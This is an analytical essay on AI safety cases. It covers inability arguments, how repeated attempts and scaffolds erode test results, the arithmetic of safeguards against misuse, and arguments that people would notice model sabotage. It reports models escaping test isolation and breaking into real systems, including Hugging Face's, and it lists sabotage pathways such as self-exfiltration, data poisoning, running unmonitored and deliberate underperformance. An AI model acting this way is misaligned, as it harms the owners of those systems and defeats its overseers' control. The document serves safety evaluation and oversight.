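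But the date determines only what the unaided person has. A test of uplift also needs to specify what the person with the model has, which should be everything available now, including other software. Google comes closest to requiring this, because it wants its testers to use suitable scaffolds and computing budgets so that they assess the systems people will probably build with a model.

OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold avoids the comparison by describing an absolute ability. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without a person's help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. The threshold doesn't change as other tools improve, but whether a model reaches it still depends on what the testers connect to the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the first model to reach the threshold,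 says that Astra had the ability "with the right tools and access".

For AI research, developers mostly use their own past progress as the baseline. Google's lower threshold is a substantial acceleration over historical rates of progress, and Anthropic's threshold includes doubling the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. Google expects that people misusing a model may work much harder to draw out its abilities than Google's testers did, but it doesn't expect other groups to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google itself does. Stating this assumption about outsiders is useful to reviewers because someone can check it later.

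Even with a clear baseline, a developer may struggle to show that a model is below a capability threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote in its record of policy changes that it was becoming harder to confidently rule out that a model had crossed its AI research threshold. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but the assessment was more subjective than the company wanted. It published a separate report on the risk of sabotage to avoid relying on that judgement alone.

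### How a true result goes stale

If a model fails a well-designed test and nobody retrains it, its scores on that test stay the same, but people can still make it more capable.

A better scaffold, the software around a model, can help it finish long tasks even when the model itself has not improved. If a model gets each step of a 20-step task right 90% of the time, and one mistake ruins the task, it succeeds in about 12% of runs (0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times). If someone adds software that recognizes a failed step and lets the model retry it once, and the second try is as good as the first, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole task about 82% of the time.

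An attacker can also let the model run for longer than a tester does. A tester has to stop at some point, perhaps after an hour or a fixed amount of computation, and records any unfinished task as a failure. An attacker with several weeks has no reason to stop that early. Memory extends the run further, because the model can continue from the previous day's notes instead of starting over.

New tool connections change which tasks a model can do. A model that only writes text can't place an order or operate a machine, however well it can explain how to do either. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology if someone could connect it to equipment and have it complete the work of making a biological threat without human intervention. A laboratory supplier could therefore move an old model towards the threshold by selling equipment that software can control.

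As computation gets cheaper, more people can afford all of this, and the same budget pays for more attempts. The number of attempts can matter more than the quality of any one of them.

Goemans and colleagues write that tools, scaffolds and further training can "dramatically improve" a model's performance on a task. OpenAI's results are consistent with this. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI associated its recent gains with models that can work longer on their own. But because the scores come from two different models, we can't tell how much of the 49-point rise came from longer runs and how much from better training.

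To tell whether a score reflects the model's limit or the testing budget, testers could keep the model fixed and run the same tasks with one, ten and a hundred times the computation, then repeat everything with a different scaffold. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget, the tests have not reached the model's limit. A reviewer cannot check this if the safety case reports a score at only one budget.

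Developers have sometimes skipped even simple ways of testing what a model can do at its best. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N, in which the model answers several times and the testers keep the best answer. The company thought it was unlikely that it had seriously underestimated the model's capabilities, and it began to track such gaps.

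### What a hundred attempts do to a 1% chance

If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a model that succeeds 1% of the time, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | over 99% |

The attacker in the template has $1,000, and each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If an attempt costs $10, he can make 100 attempts and will probably succeed at least once. If the price falls to $2, he can make 500 and will almost certainly succeed. Neither the model nor the attacker has changed, and a tester who repeats the original test will still measure a 1% success rate.

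Real attempts are often not independent, and then the formula can be far off. One reason is that some targets may be harder than others. Suppose half of all targets are impossible for the model and it has a 2% chance on each of the rest. Its average success rate is still 1%, but 100 attempts on a single target succeed only about 43% of the time, and no number of attempts will bring that above 50%. This lower figure should reassure a developer only if the attacker cares which target he hits. An attacker who tries 100 different targets once each again has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

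Attempts also help less when success is hard to recognize. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver knows at once whether it has the flag. A chemist may need weeks to find out whether a recipe works, so 500 recipes are little use to her unless she has the means to check them. Defenders may also notice early failures and fix the weakness before a later attempt.

But the formula can also understate the danger if the model has memory, because a model that learns from its failures is more likely to succeed on its fiftieth attempt than on its first.

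The same arithmetic shows how much testing an inability claim needs. A model with a 1% chance of succeeding on each attempt will fail ten times in a row about 90% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence. Suppose a developer wants the chance of any success over 500 independent attempts to be below 5%. The chance per attempt then has to be below about one in 10,000. Establishing that with 95% confidence from test results alone would take about 29,000 consecutive failures. The developer can argue for the claim in other ways, such as by showing that the model never gets past an early step, but it should still say how many attempts the claim allows for.

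### When the test environment was the wrong assumption

In July and August 2026, three organisations disclosed that models had acted outside the limits of cybersecurity tests. The table mentions Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first two rows are based on Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and the third is based on OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

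| Incident | What the testers assumed | What turned out to be true |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, disclosed on 30 July | An outside company's test environment had no internet access | It did have access, and Claude models entered real computer systems without permission in three incidents |
| AISI, disclosed on 4 August | A model with intentional internet access would keep to the exercise | Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet |
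| OpenAI and Hugging Face, disclosed in July | Isolation controls would keep the models inside the test | The models got past the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's |

(The assumption in AISI's row is an inference from the decision to give the model access.)

In all three incidents, the testers had removed or reduced the model's cyber safeguards so they could measure its full ability. The incidents are therefore poor evidence about what an ordinary customer could get these models to do, but better evidence about test environments, which safety cases usually treat as neutral places to collect results.

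Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model that reached Hugging Face because the company had underestimated what the model could do.

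So the test itself depended on an informal inability argument. The company decided how closely to watch the model partly by guessing at the abilities the test was supposed to measure. Any developer that tests for a dangerous ability faces this problem, and the only safe solution is to contain the model as if it has the ability.

The incidents also suggest that test scores may be misleading. Anthropic now asks testers to confirm beforehand that each exercise has a solution, because a model whose target is offline will often look for another way to finish. A program that only checks for the flag would record such a run as a failure. In an inability argument, failures count as evidence of safety, so a run in which the model broke into a real system could strengthen the developer's case. None of the three disclosures describes that exact mistake, but a reviewer should ask whether anyone read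 the transcripts of the failed runs.

In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic blames the models' recklessness and motivated reasoning as well as the set-up. It had told the models that the environment was simulated, and they may have explained away signs that it wasn't. The company acknowledges that being told they had no internet access, when they did, may have made them doubt that the systems they saw were real.

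Both companies have since added checks for some of these assumptions. Anthropic wants outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, phrase limits as instructions instead of descriptions, and monitor the model as it works. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. It also plans to revise the *Preparedness Framework* to better reflect the environments models operate in.

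### Inability in a reorganized society

OpenAI can no longer argue that its strongest models lack the most dangerous cyber skills. On 7 August 2026 it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. Two days later it released the model broadly, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). The case for Astra therefore has to rest on safeguards. Inability arguments remain available for weaker models, which are the ones that become cheap enough to run 500 times.

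Goemans and colleagues sort attackers into tiers by their own skill and by what they can do with $1,000. These tiers would be much less informative if society reorganized around AI. Once everyone delegates work to agents, even a person with no security training has software that keeps memory, uses tools and runs overnight. One more model would add almost nothing to what that person already has, however dangerous the combined software had become. If a developer instead used 2021 as the baseline and included all the surrounding software, nearly every model would appear to provide uplift. With either baseline, the threshold would no longer help the developer decide which models need protections.

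The number of attacks could also grow without anyone becoming more skilled. If a criminal runs a thousand agents, each as skilled as he is, no attacker has moved up a tier, and the template's claim about uplift remains true.

More services would also accept instructions from software, so a model could do damage through ordinary permissions. Knight Capital's faulty code did its damage with only a connection to the market. An argument that a model can't hack into a system doesn't cover a model that someone has given access to it.

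Most of the template's own checks would still come out well:

| Check | Still passed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score of the model in its original test set-up | Yes | Neither has changed |
| Comparison with people who used only internet search | Yes | The developer recorded their scores before release |
| Independent review of the test | Yes | The test was sound when the developer ran it |
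| Check that the model didn't underperform on purpose | Yes | It was hiding nothing |
| Monitoring for novel attacks | Probably | The attacks are familiar, only cheaper and more frequent |
| Search of leaderboards for better scaffolds | No | People have published better ones |
| Fresh attempt to get the best performance from the model | No | New tools and longer runs raise the score |

The last two checks would only fail if someone repeated them after release. Google assesses a new frontier model before its first release, and assesses later versions if their abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier reasoning. It may test more often when progress is fast, and it watches for incidents, but it doesn't automatically reassess a model that hasn't changed. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models, so it at least discusses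 old ones. However, the report can rely on old scores, and since the policy has no cyber threshold, Anthropic could follow it without asking whether an old model had become useful for cyberattacks.

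## Attackers and defenders: when the case says safeguards prevent misuse

Once a model can help with serious harm, its developer has to argue that people who want that help won't get it. OpenAI has to make this argument about Astra and cyberattacks, and Anthropic has to make it about biology. Anthropic judges that its Mythos 5.1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company released a related model, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as the previous version.

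Developers argue that getting past refusals, filters and account checks takes more effort than almost any attacker will spend. A developer can measure that effort by paying people to try. The argument also depends on facts about the world, including how many attackers there are, how patient they are and what else they could use instead.

### From red-team hours to expected harm

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) worked out this argument for a hypothetical developer. They assume the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. They count a project as an attempt only if the attacker works on it for more than two weeks. The safeguards include refusal training, identity checks, account bans and classifiers (AI models that read requests and answers and block the harmful ones).

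The calculation has five steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered.
2. A red team tries to get answers, and the developer records how many hours each member spends per request. Banning the red team's accounts would interrupt the test, so the developer adds a time penalty for each ban instead.
3. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success grows with the time he puts in, both without the model and with a version that answers everything.
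4. The developer adds the red team's hours to the estimate for the unprotected model. Suppose a novice would have a 6% chance after 10 weeks with that model, and the safeguards cost him another 30 weeks. He now needs 40 weeks to reach 6%.
5. Experts estimate how many novices start each year and how long they keep going. If most give up well before week 40, the safeguards have removed most of the risk.

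The yearly risk is then

*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year, *D* is the average damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is just the average chance of success across all attackers. Uplift is the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk without it. The red team's results affect only *p*(*t*), and the developer has to get the other three inputs from expert judgement.

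Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind this model. They admit that some are false but think a developer can err on the safe side with all of them. One is that the number of attempts each year is fixed. Another is that the AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes, so it doesn't lead anyone to make an attempt who otherwise wouldn't have.

After release, the red team keeps searching for weaknesses, and the developer promises to correct any dangerous deployment within a month. To check whether a month is fast enough, the authors simulated a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on any question in a field, suddenly appearing. In their example, the risk took three months to cross the developer's threshold because attackers need time to use the model's help. The authors call the one-month figure arbitrary and concede that such a case is hard to make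 for harms that need only a few requests or a few days.

### The same safeguards with different attackers

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the added risk depends on the attackers. Suppose an attacker succeeds 1% of the time without the model and 6% of the time with an unprotected one. The safeguards are tedious enough that only 4% of attackers get past them, and the rest get no help from the model. The model then raises the average chance of success per attempt by 4% of 5 percentage points, or 0.2 points.

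With 100 attempts a year, that makes 0.2 extra successes a year, or one every five years. With 1,000 attempts, it makes two a year. If the developer's limit is one extra success a year, the safety case holds at 100 attempts and fails at 1,000, even though red-team tests would give the same results in both cases.

In the table below there are 100 attempts a year unless the row gives another number.

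| What changes | Extra successes a year because of this model | All successes a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Twice as many attackers get past the safeguards, or each gains twice as much from doing so | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Every attacker gets past the safeguards | 5 | 6 |
| A public jailbreak works for one month | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| A public jailbreak works for six months | 2.6 | 3.6 |
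| A free model without safeguards gives half as much help | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| A free model without safeguards gives the same help | 0 | 6 |
| 1,000 attempts, all of which would have happened anyway | 2 | 12 |
| 1,000 attempts, 900 of them prompted by this model | 11 | 12 |

(The jailbreak rows assume that a one-month opening gives full help to one-twelfth of the attempts. For projects that take many months, this probably overstates the effect of a short opening.)

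The number of attempts changes the result most, and it matters why that number rises. If 1,000 people would have tried anyway, the model adds only 0.2 percentage points to each person's chance of success. But if 900 of them started because the model made the project look feasible, the model accounts for those 900 people's entire 1.2% chance. The formula in the example case can't produce the 11 in the last row because it uses the same number of attempts with and without the model.

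Slow responses and skill at evading safeguards can add at most 5 successes per 100 attempts, because even an unprotected model would yield only that many. The number of attempts has no such limit. The inputs are also multiplied together, so 1,000 attempts combined with a six-month jailbreak would give 26 extra successes.

The two columns move in opposite directions when someone releases a free model that is just as helpful. The developer's own uplift falls to zero, which makes its safety case look better, while the number of successful attacks rises from 1.2 to 6. The developer would be right that withdrawing its model would no longer prevent any attacks. But a health ministry that read "no marginal risk" as good news would be badly misled, so a safety case should give both the developer's uplift and the total number of successful attacks.

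### What Anthropic assumed about attackers

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It applied this rating both to the risk its own models add and to the risk in a hypothetical industry where every developer had similar models and practices. The table's right-hand column shows neither of these estimates. A company that publishes a model's weights can't have similar practices, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

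The published section gives no estimate of how many people try to make such weapons. Its main assumption about attackers is that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months. Anthropic therefore concentrates on jailbreaks that work across the whole subject and leave the model's abilities intact, and worries less about tricks that work briefly. It concedes that an attacker might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, and says it would be less confident in its safeguards if that were the case.

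Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this assumption in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August report. He argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single good answer could solve. The disagreement is partly about whether attackers mainly lack knowledge or hands-on skill, and Anthropic notes that experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

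The February evidence on response time was mixed. In an earlier analysis, Anthropic had expected a highly effective public jailbreak to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. By February it knew of none in more than six months. But it took longer than it had hoped to fix jailbreaks reported privately by outside testers and through a programme that pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak.

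Anthropic's August report covered events up to 15 July. The comparison here draws on Mowshowitz and on The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

| | February | August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk from known weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low but not negligible |
| Platforms where contractors rate the models | Left out | Included, and February's rating corrected to low |
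| Help an attacker needs | Dozens of answers over weeks or months | Sustained help still thought more dangerous than a single exchange |
| Threshold for novel weapons | AI that can "significantly help" attackers | AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts |

The new threshold makes the two reports hard to compare. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote in August that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant attackers but don't meet the new threshold. The models might well have met the threshold under its old wording.

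Anthropic published estimates for novel weapons. Mowshowitz reports that it gave each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of trying, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success, and each successful weapon a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per group. The overall estimates he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is consistent with about ten groups. If easier access to expertise raised the number of capable groups to 100, the upper end would be nearly one in five. Mowshowitz thinks several of the ranges are too low, and he warns that the conclusion is no longer reassuring once more groups count as well resourced.

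### Eleven months without filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. The Next Web reports that roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so nobody was warned. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and Anthropic wrote that an attacker could probably have got a job at one of those vendors.

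This was a failed assumption about coverage. Anthropic had tested the classifiers extensively, and nothing in the incident suggests that they worked badly where they were running. But those tests could support a claim about all its users only if the classifiers were running everywhere. In February, Anthropic described regular checks that its filters blocked the same content on Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, but it didn't list the contractor platforms. It also wrote in a footnote that any period with its output classifiers down would be worse than a public jailbreak, and that it expected such periods to be rare, although one had already lasted nine months.

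The example case by Clymer and colleagues would probably have missed this too. Its claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own commitments and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both willing and able to remove them. Anthropic's safeguards lapsed without anyone outside the company removing them.

Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed during those months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, and 757 of them came from Anthropic's teams. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

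That is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, though a careful attacker might have phrased questions so that Sonnet 5 didn't flag them. Anthropic was also reassured because most of the conversations were short. This again assumes that attackers need sustained help, so the short conversations are less reassuring if Mowshowitz is right about single answers.

The gap also makes little difference in the simplified calculation. If one attacker in 100 had taken a contractor job and got the model's full help, the expected number of extra successes would have risen from 0.2 to about 0.25. More worryingly, Anthropic concluded that there are now more likely to be other gaps of this kind that it doesn't know about. It can't be very confident that it has found every unfiltered route when it found this one only after eleven months.

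A second incident on the same platforms shows that response time can understate how long unauthorized access was possible. A few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview had been accessible for about two of those weeks. The one-month period promised in the example case also starts when the developer identifies the risk. An attacker benefits from the whole period, so the safety case should also count the time before discovery.

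### What developers know about the inputs

No developer has a good count of misuse attempts. Developers instead publish threat intelligence reports on the malicious users they have caught. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware. The share of these users that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the next, according to the news digest AI Brief (2026).

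These numbers can't stand in for *a* in the formula. A rise in bans could mean more attackers or better detection, and the bans don't include anyone who escaped notice or used another company's model. There is even less evidence on biological misuse. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, covers five possible cases that Anthropic described in September 2026. The users had evaded regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. In one case, according to WDBO, someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often such attempts occur.

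There is better evidence that an attacker's skill is a poor guide to what they can do. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes a political activist, several criminals and a state spy who each kept up campaigns against many victims. The company says each campaign would have required many skilled people a year earlier. The activist used stolen keys to AI accounts, and one group of criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks. Identity checks don't slow down attackers who use someone else's account.

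Anthropic found no malicious use of its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class, apart from one case of distillation, in which someone trains a new model on another model's answers. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work, which may explain why it found so little misuse. But attackers may also have been getting what they needed from weaker models, or the investigators may have missed some attackers.

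The red team's skill matters as well. Mowshowitz reads the August report as showing that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. The paid programme had averaged more than 100 active participants a month, so even a large search may find much less than the best attackers could. If one of those attackers publishes a jailbreak, a novice can use it without having the same skill.

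Uplift trials measure how much a model helps, but their results are hard to put into the formula. In a trial that Anthropic reported in February, participants had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Every plan still contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A later trial with Mythos Preview used PhD biologists with no weapons expertise. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's evaluations, reports that none of them wrote a plan that graders considered both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

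A score on a written plan doesn't measure the probability that the plan would succeed, and a two-day trial gives little evidence about an attacker who gets help for months. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't easily translate such results into estimates of real danger. The trials are also expensive, and although the February report covered Claude Opus 4.6, its trial figures came from the older Opus 4. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's later judgement about Mythos 5.1 and novel weapons, also notes how much that judgement depends on evaluations run by people.

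For substitute models, the important number is how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best protected ones. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* warns that agents can already run long cyber operations using open-weight models. *Defense Factory*, the longer version of that page, draws the lag as a gap between two curves but labels them as illustrations, not measurements or forecasts. A safety case needs to state the lag in months and justify that figure.

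The lag also depends partly on the developer. Mowshowitz explains that one reason for Anthropic to prevent distillation is that the copy might have the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. If the free substitute were distilled from a developer's own model, that developer would have a weak claim that its marginal risk had fallen to zero.

### The defender's window

So far the calculation has counted only how AI helps attackers. Defenders use AI too, and their gains fit into the same formula. Clymer and colleagues explain that measures outside the model can make attacks less likely to succeed or reduce the damage when they do. If hospitals and software companies halved the damage from each successful attack, expected harm would halve, even if the safeguards stayed the same.

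In cybersecurity defenders have a further advantage that the formula leaves out. It treats attempts as independent, so ten times as many attempts bring ten times as many successes. But when a company repairs a flaw in its software, it closes that route to all 1,000 attackers at once. (Attackers can share a discovery just as widely before the repair.)

OpenAI has built a policy argument on this. After the Hugging Face incident, Brockman, the company's president, wrote *The Defender's Window*, urging organisations to improve their security with unprecedented speed. In October 2026 OpenAI defined the window as a limited opportunity to strengthen protections before advanced offensive abilities become widely available, and in an accompanying blueprint it called the advantage "meaningful but potentially temporary".

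OpenAI gives two reasons why defenders are ahead of attackers. Defenders can give their agents direct access to their own code, and they have frontier models while attackers rely on weaker open-weight ones. The advantage from code access should last, at least for software whose source is private. The advantage from better models will end when open-weight models match today's frontier models, unless frontier models keep improving and defenders keep adopting them.

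The second reason also assumes that attackers can't use frontier models. Yet the Russian espionage group in Anthropic's September report used Claude throughout its operations. When security products detected the group's malware, its agents rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic concluded that capable attackers can now, at least in theory, get around such defences faster than defenders can develop them. So the defender's window depends partly on safeguards that keep attackers from using the best models. If a developer cites the window as a reason to worry less about its safeguards, its argument is circular.

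How much defenders gain depends on how fast they repair the flaws they find. Suppose a company's AI agents find 1,000 serious flaws in a week, its engineers can fix 100 a month, and open-weight models catch up with the agents after six months. By then the engineers have fixed 600 flaws, and they would have fixed no more if the agents had worked faster. Attackers can find the other 400 with a free model.

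The published figures are mostly about finding flaws rather than fixing them. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing found 10,000 critical flaws in a month, but doesn't say how many have been fixed. OpenAI put more than 250 people to work on finding and fixing flaws in its own systems with the urgency of a live incident. It counts the reports that staff marked as done or resolved, and notes that this doesn't mean anyone independently verified the repairs. Few water companies could spare 250 people, and OpenAI itself lists underfunded maintenance and weak access controls among problems that have lasted for decades. More capable models don't solve either by themselves.

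OpenAI has a commercial interest in defenders buying more AI, but the argument is reasonable for software. It depends on defenders keeping their lead, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, which announced help for organisations with this work, already calls the window "narrowing". A safety case that relies on this argument should state how long the developer expects the lead to last and what evidence would show that it had ended.

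The argument is much weaker for biology. In February Anthropic said it treats biological weapons as a priority partly because robust defences against them are hard to build, and contrasted them with cyberattacks. It also said there might be no early warning. Producing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than sending out a software update, so a developer that relies on fast defence against cyberattacks can't assume the same for biological weapons.

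### When attackers can delegate the tedious part

The red team in the example case measures safeguards by the hours of human work needed to evade them, and most of the protection comes from attackers giving up. If society reorganized around AI, an attacker could hand the tedious part to an agent, and thirty weeks of evasion might take very little of his own time. A red team that still worked by hand would record the same hours as before, while the real situation moved towards the row of the table in which every attacker gets past the safeguards.

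Developers can partly fix this by giving the red team the best agents that attackers could get and recording the money and calendar time the team uses. Calendar time still matters because it gives the developer a chance to notice the attack. Agents could also speed up the defence by searching for jailbreaks and retraining the classifiers as soon as they find one.

The number of attempts would rise too, since one criminal can run many agents. Clymer and colleagues count novices who each spend weeks on a project and need a fixed number of answers a day, a model that would no longer describe cybercrime. Biological misuse would change more slowly as long as people have to do the laboratory work.

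Legitimate demand could weaken the safeguards as well. Some biologists need answers that the classifiers block, so Anthropic exempts certain customers after vetting them. In February, one life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions, and a few hundred other users had them. Anthropic was also willing to serve its models without the classifiers to any authorized user on the US government's classified networks. It expects to grant more exemptions. If most biological research comes to depend on AI, a growing share of the people who know enough to cause harm will use the model without the classifiers, and the safety case will rely on whoever vets them.

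## Users and reviewers: when the case says people would notice

A model can also do harm that nobody wants, by pursuing a goal its developer never intended or by breaking a rule to finish an ordinary task. Anthropic's argument that this behavior won't lead to a catastrophe relies heavily on somebody noticing in time, such as a customer, a researcher using the model or a colleague reviewing code it wrote.

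*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) gives the first version of the argument and rates the risk as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic has since revised the argument three times.

### The February argument and its eight pathways

The February 2026 version is about sabotage, in which a model with powerful access inside an organisation tampers with its systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, the model its staff used most, and made four claims:

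1. A model trained with Anthropic's current methods is unlikely to have dangerous goals that it pursues consistently across many situations. Earlier, similar models had been in wide use without showing warning signs.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. It still made visible mistakes, such as deleting files by accident.
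4. The model can't reliably carry out long plans, or work out complicated ones without writing down its reasoning. This makes it hard to do anything ambitious and harmful without getting caught.

Anthropic thought none of the first three claims was enough on its own. It was also less sure about context-dependent misalignment, where a model takes on a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations that the tests may have missed.

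In its February report, Anthropic considers serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical tasks and people are heavily involved in reviewing their output. It considers the harm "highly plausible" if models routinely do significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do. Anthropic adds that models about as capable as its own research scientists would probably be used this way. It therefore expected one of the main supports for its argument to weaken as its models improved.

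In February Anthropic placed itself closer to the first situation. Claude did not commonly do any critical part of the company's research without frequent human participation and review. A model that underperformed on purpose was therefore unlikely to make a safety experiment take more than four times as long. Anthropic expected this to change too.

People also appear somewhere in the argument about each of the eight pathways to catastrophe:

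| Pathway | Bad actions needed | Who might notice | Anthropic's rating of monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many, simple | Staff who take part in the work | Weak |
| Sabotaging selected safety research | Few, complex | Researchers watching the model work | Moderate |
| Leaving security holes for later models | Few, complex | Staff reviewing code | Moderate |
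| Poisoning later models' training data | Some, moderately complex | Staff spot-checking the data | Moderate |
| Copying itself to an outside computer | Few, complex | Staff who see unusual network traffic | Moderate |
| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic | Some, complex | Staff who see unexplained use of chips | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at another AI developer | Varied | That developer's operators | Moderate |
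| Distorting decisions in a major government | Many, moderately complex | The government's operators | Weak |

(The rating covers automatic monitoring as well as people.)

Anthropic had little evidence about how reliable these people were. It had put "only modest effort" into evaluating staff reports of bad behaviour, and wasn't confident that they would reveal every important problem. Outside the company, it had no monitoring aimed at sabotage and relied on voluntary reports from customers and researchers.

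For the last two pathways, Anthropic expected operators to notice from the model's visible reasoning or from clumsy or inexplicable behaviour. This assumes that the model is clumsy and that the operator is paying attention and knows what competent work looks like. Models become less clumsy as they improve, and operators have less reason to pay attention when the model makes fewer mistakes.

Anthropic also listed circumstances that would undermine the argument. One was a critical safety or security research function in which models did nearly all the important work and no human expert routinely reviewed it closely enough to spot serious problems. This condition is sensible because it depends on whether the review could find anything. But it sets no numerical threshold, so a team that reviews a little less each month may never notice that it has met the condition.

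### The August version

By August, Anthropic had rebuilt the argument around Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering tasks.

The new version divides misalignment into the kinds Anthropic already knows about and two severe kinds it might have missed. One of these is pervasive and would appear across a broad range of inputs. The other depends on context. For each kind,

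expected harm = chance that it exists × harm if nothing stops it × share of the harm that nobody stops

Anthropic supports the estimate with eight claims:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately get around the company's oversight.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely.
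4. The expected harm from unknown, severe and context-dependent misalignment is low.
5. If known or context-dependent misalignment threatens a catastrophe, somebody will probably stop it.
6. If the misalignment is pervasive and unknown, somebody is only "somewhat likely" to stop it.
7. The eight pathways, which are largely the same as in February, cover the risk well enough.
8. The risk that someone deliberately makes a model misaligned is low.

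The first claim supports most of the others, and Anthropic acknowledges that several would fail if it were false. For example, Anthropic hasn't seen a model carry out covert sabotage, but this is reassuring only if an attempt would probably have been noticed.

The fifth claim depends most directly on somebody noticing. For most threats from use inside Anthropic, the company argues that a misaligned model would need several attempts, that many of these would be monitored, and that Anthropic would detect at least one and act before the harm became irreversible. It argues that use outside the company is less likely to lead to catastrophic harm because outsiders use the models less and with more caution.

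In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", though higher than for earlier models. In August, Anthropic raised its overall risk rating to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but thought its arguments would probably still justify "very low".

The two ratings also cover different risks. February's definition included innocent mistakes by models in high-stakes situations, but Mowshowitz points out that the August definition excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Those are probably most of what gets past an overworked reviewer, so the increase from "very low" to "low" may understate how much the wider risk has grown.

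### How closely people watch their agents

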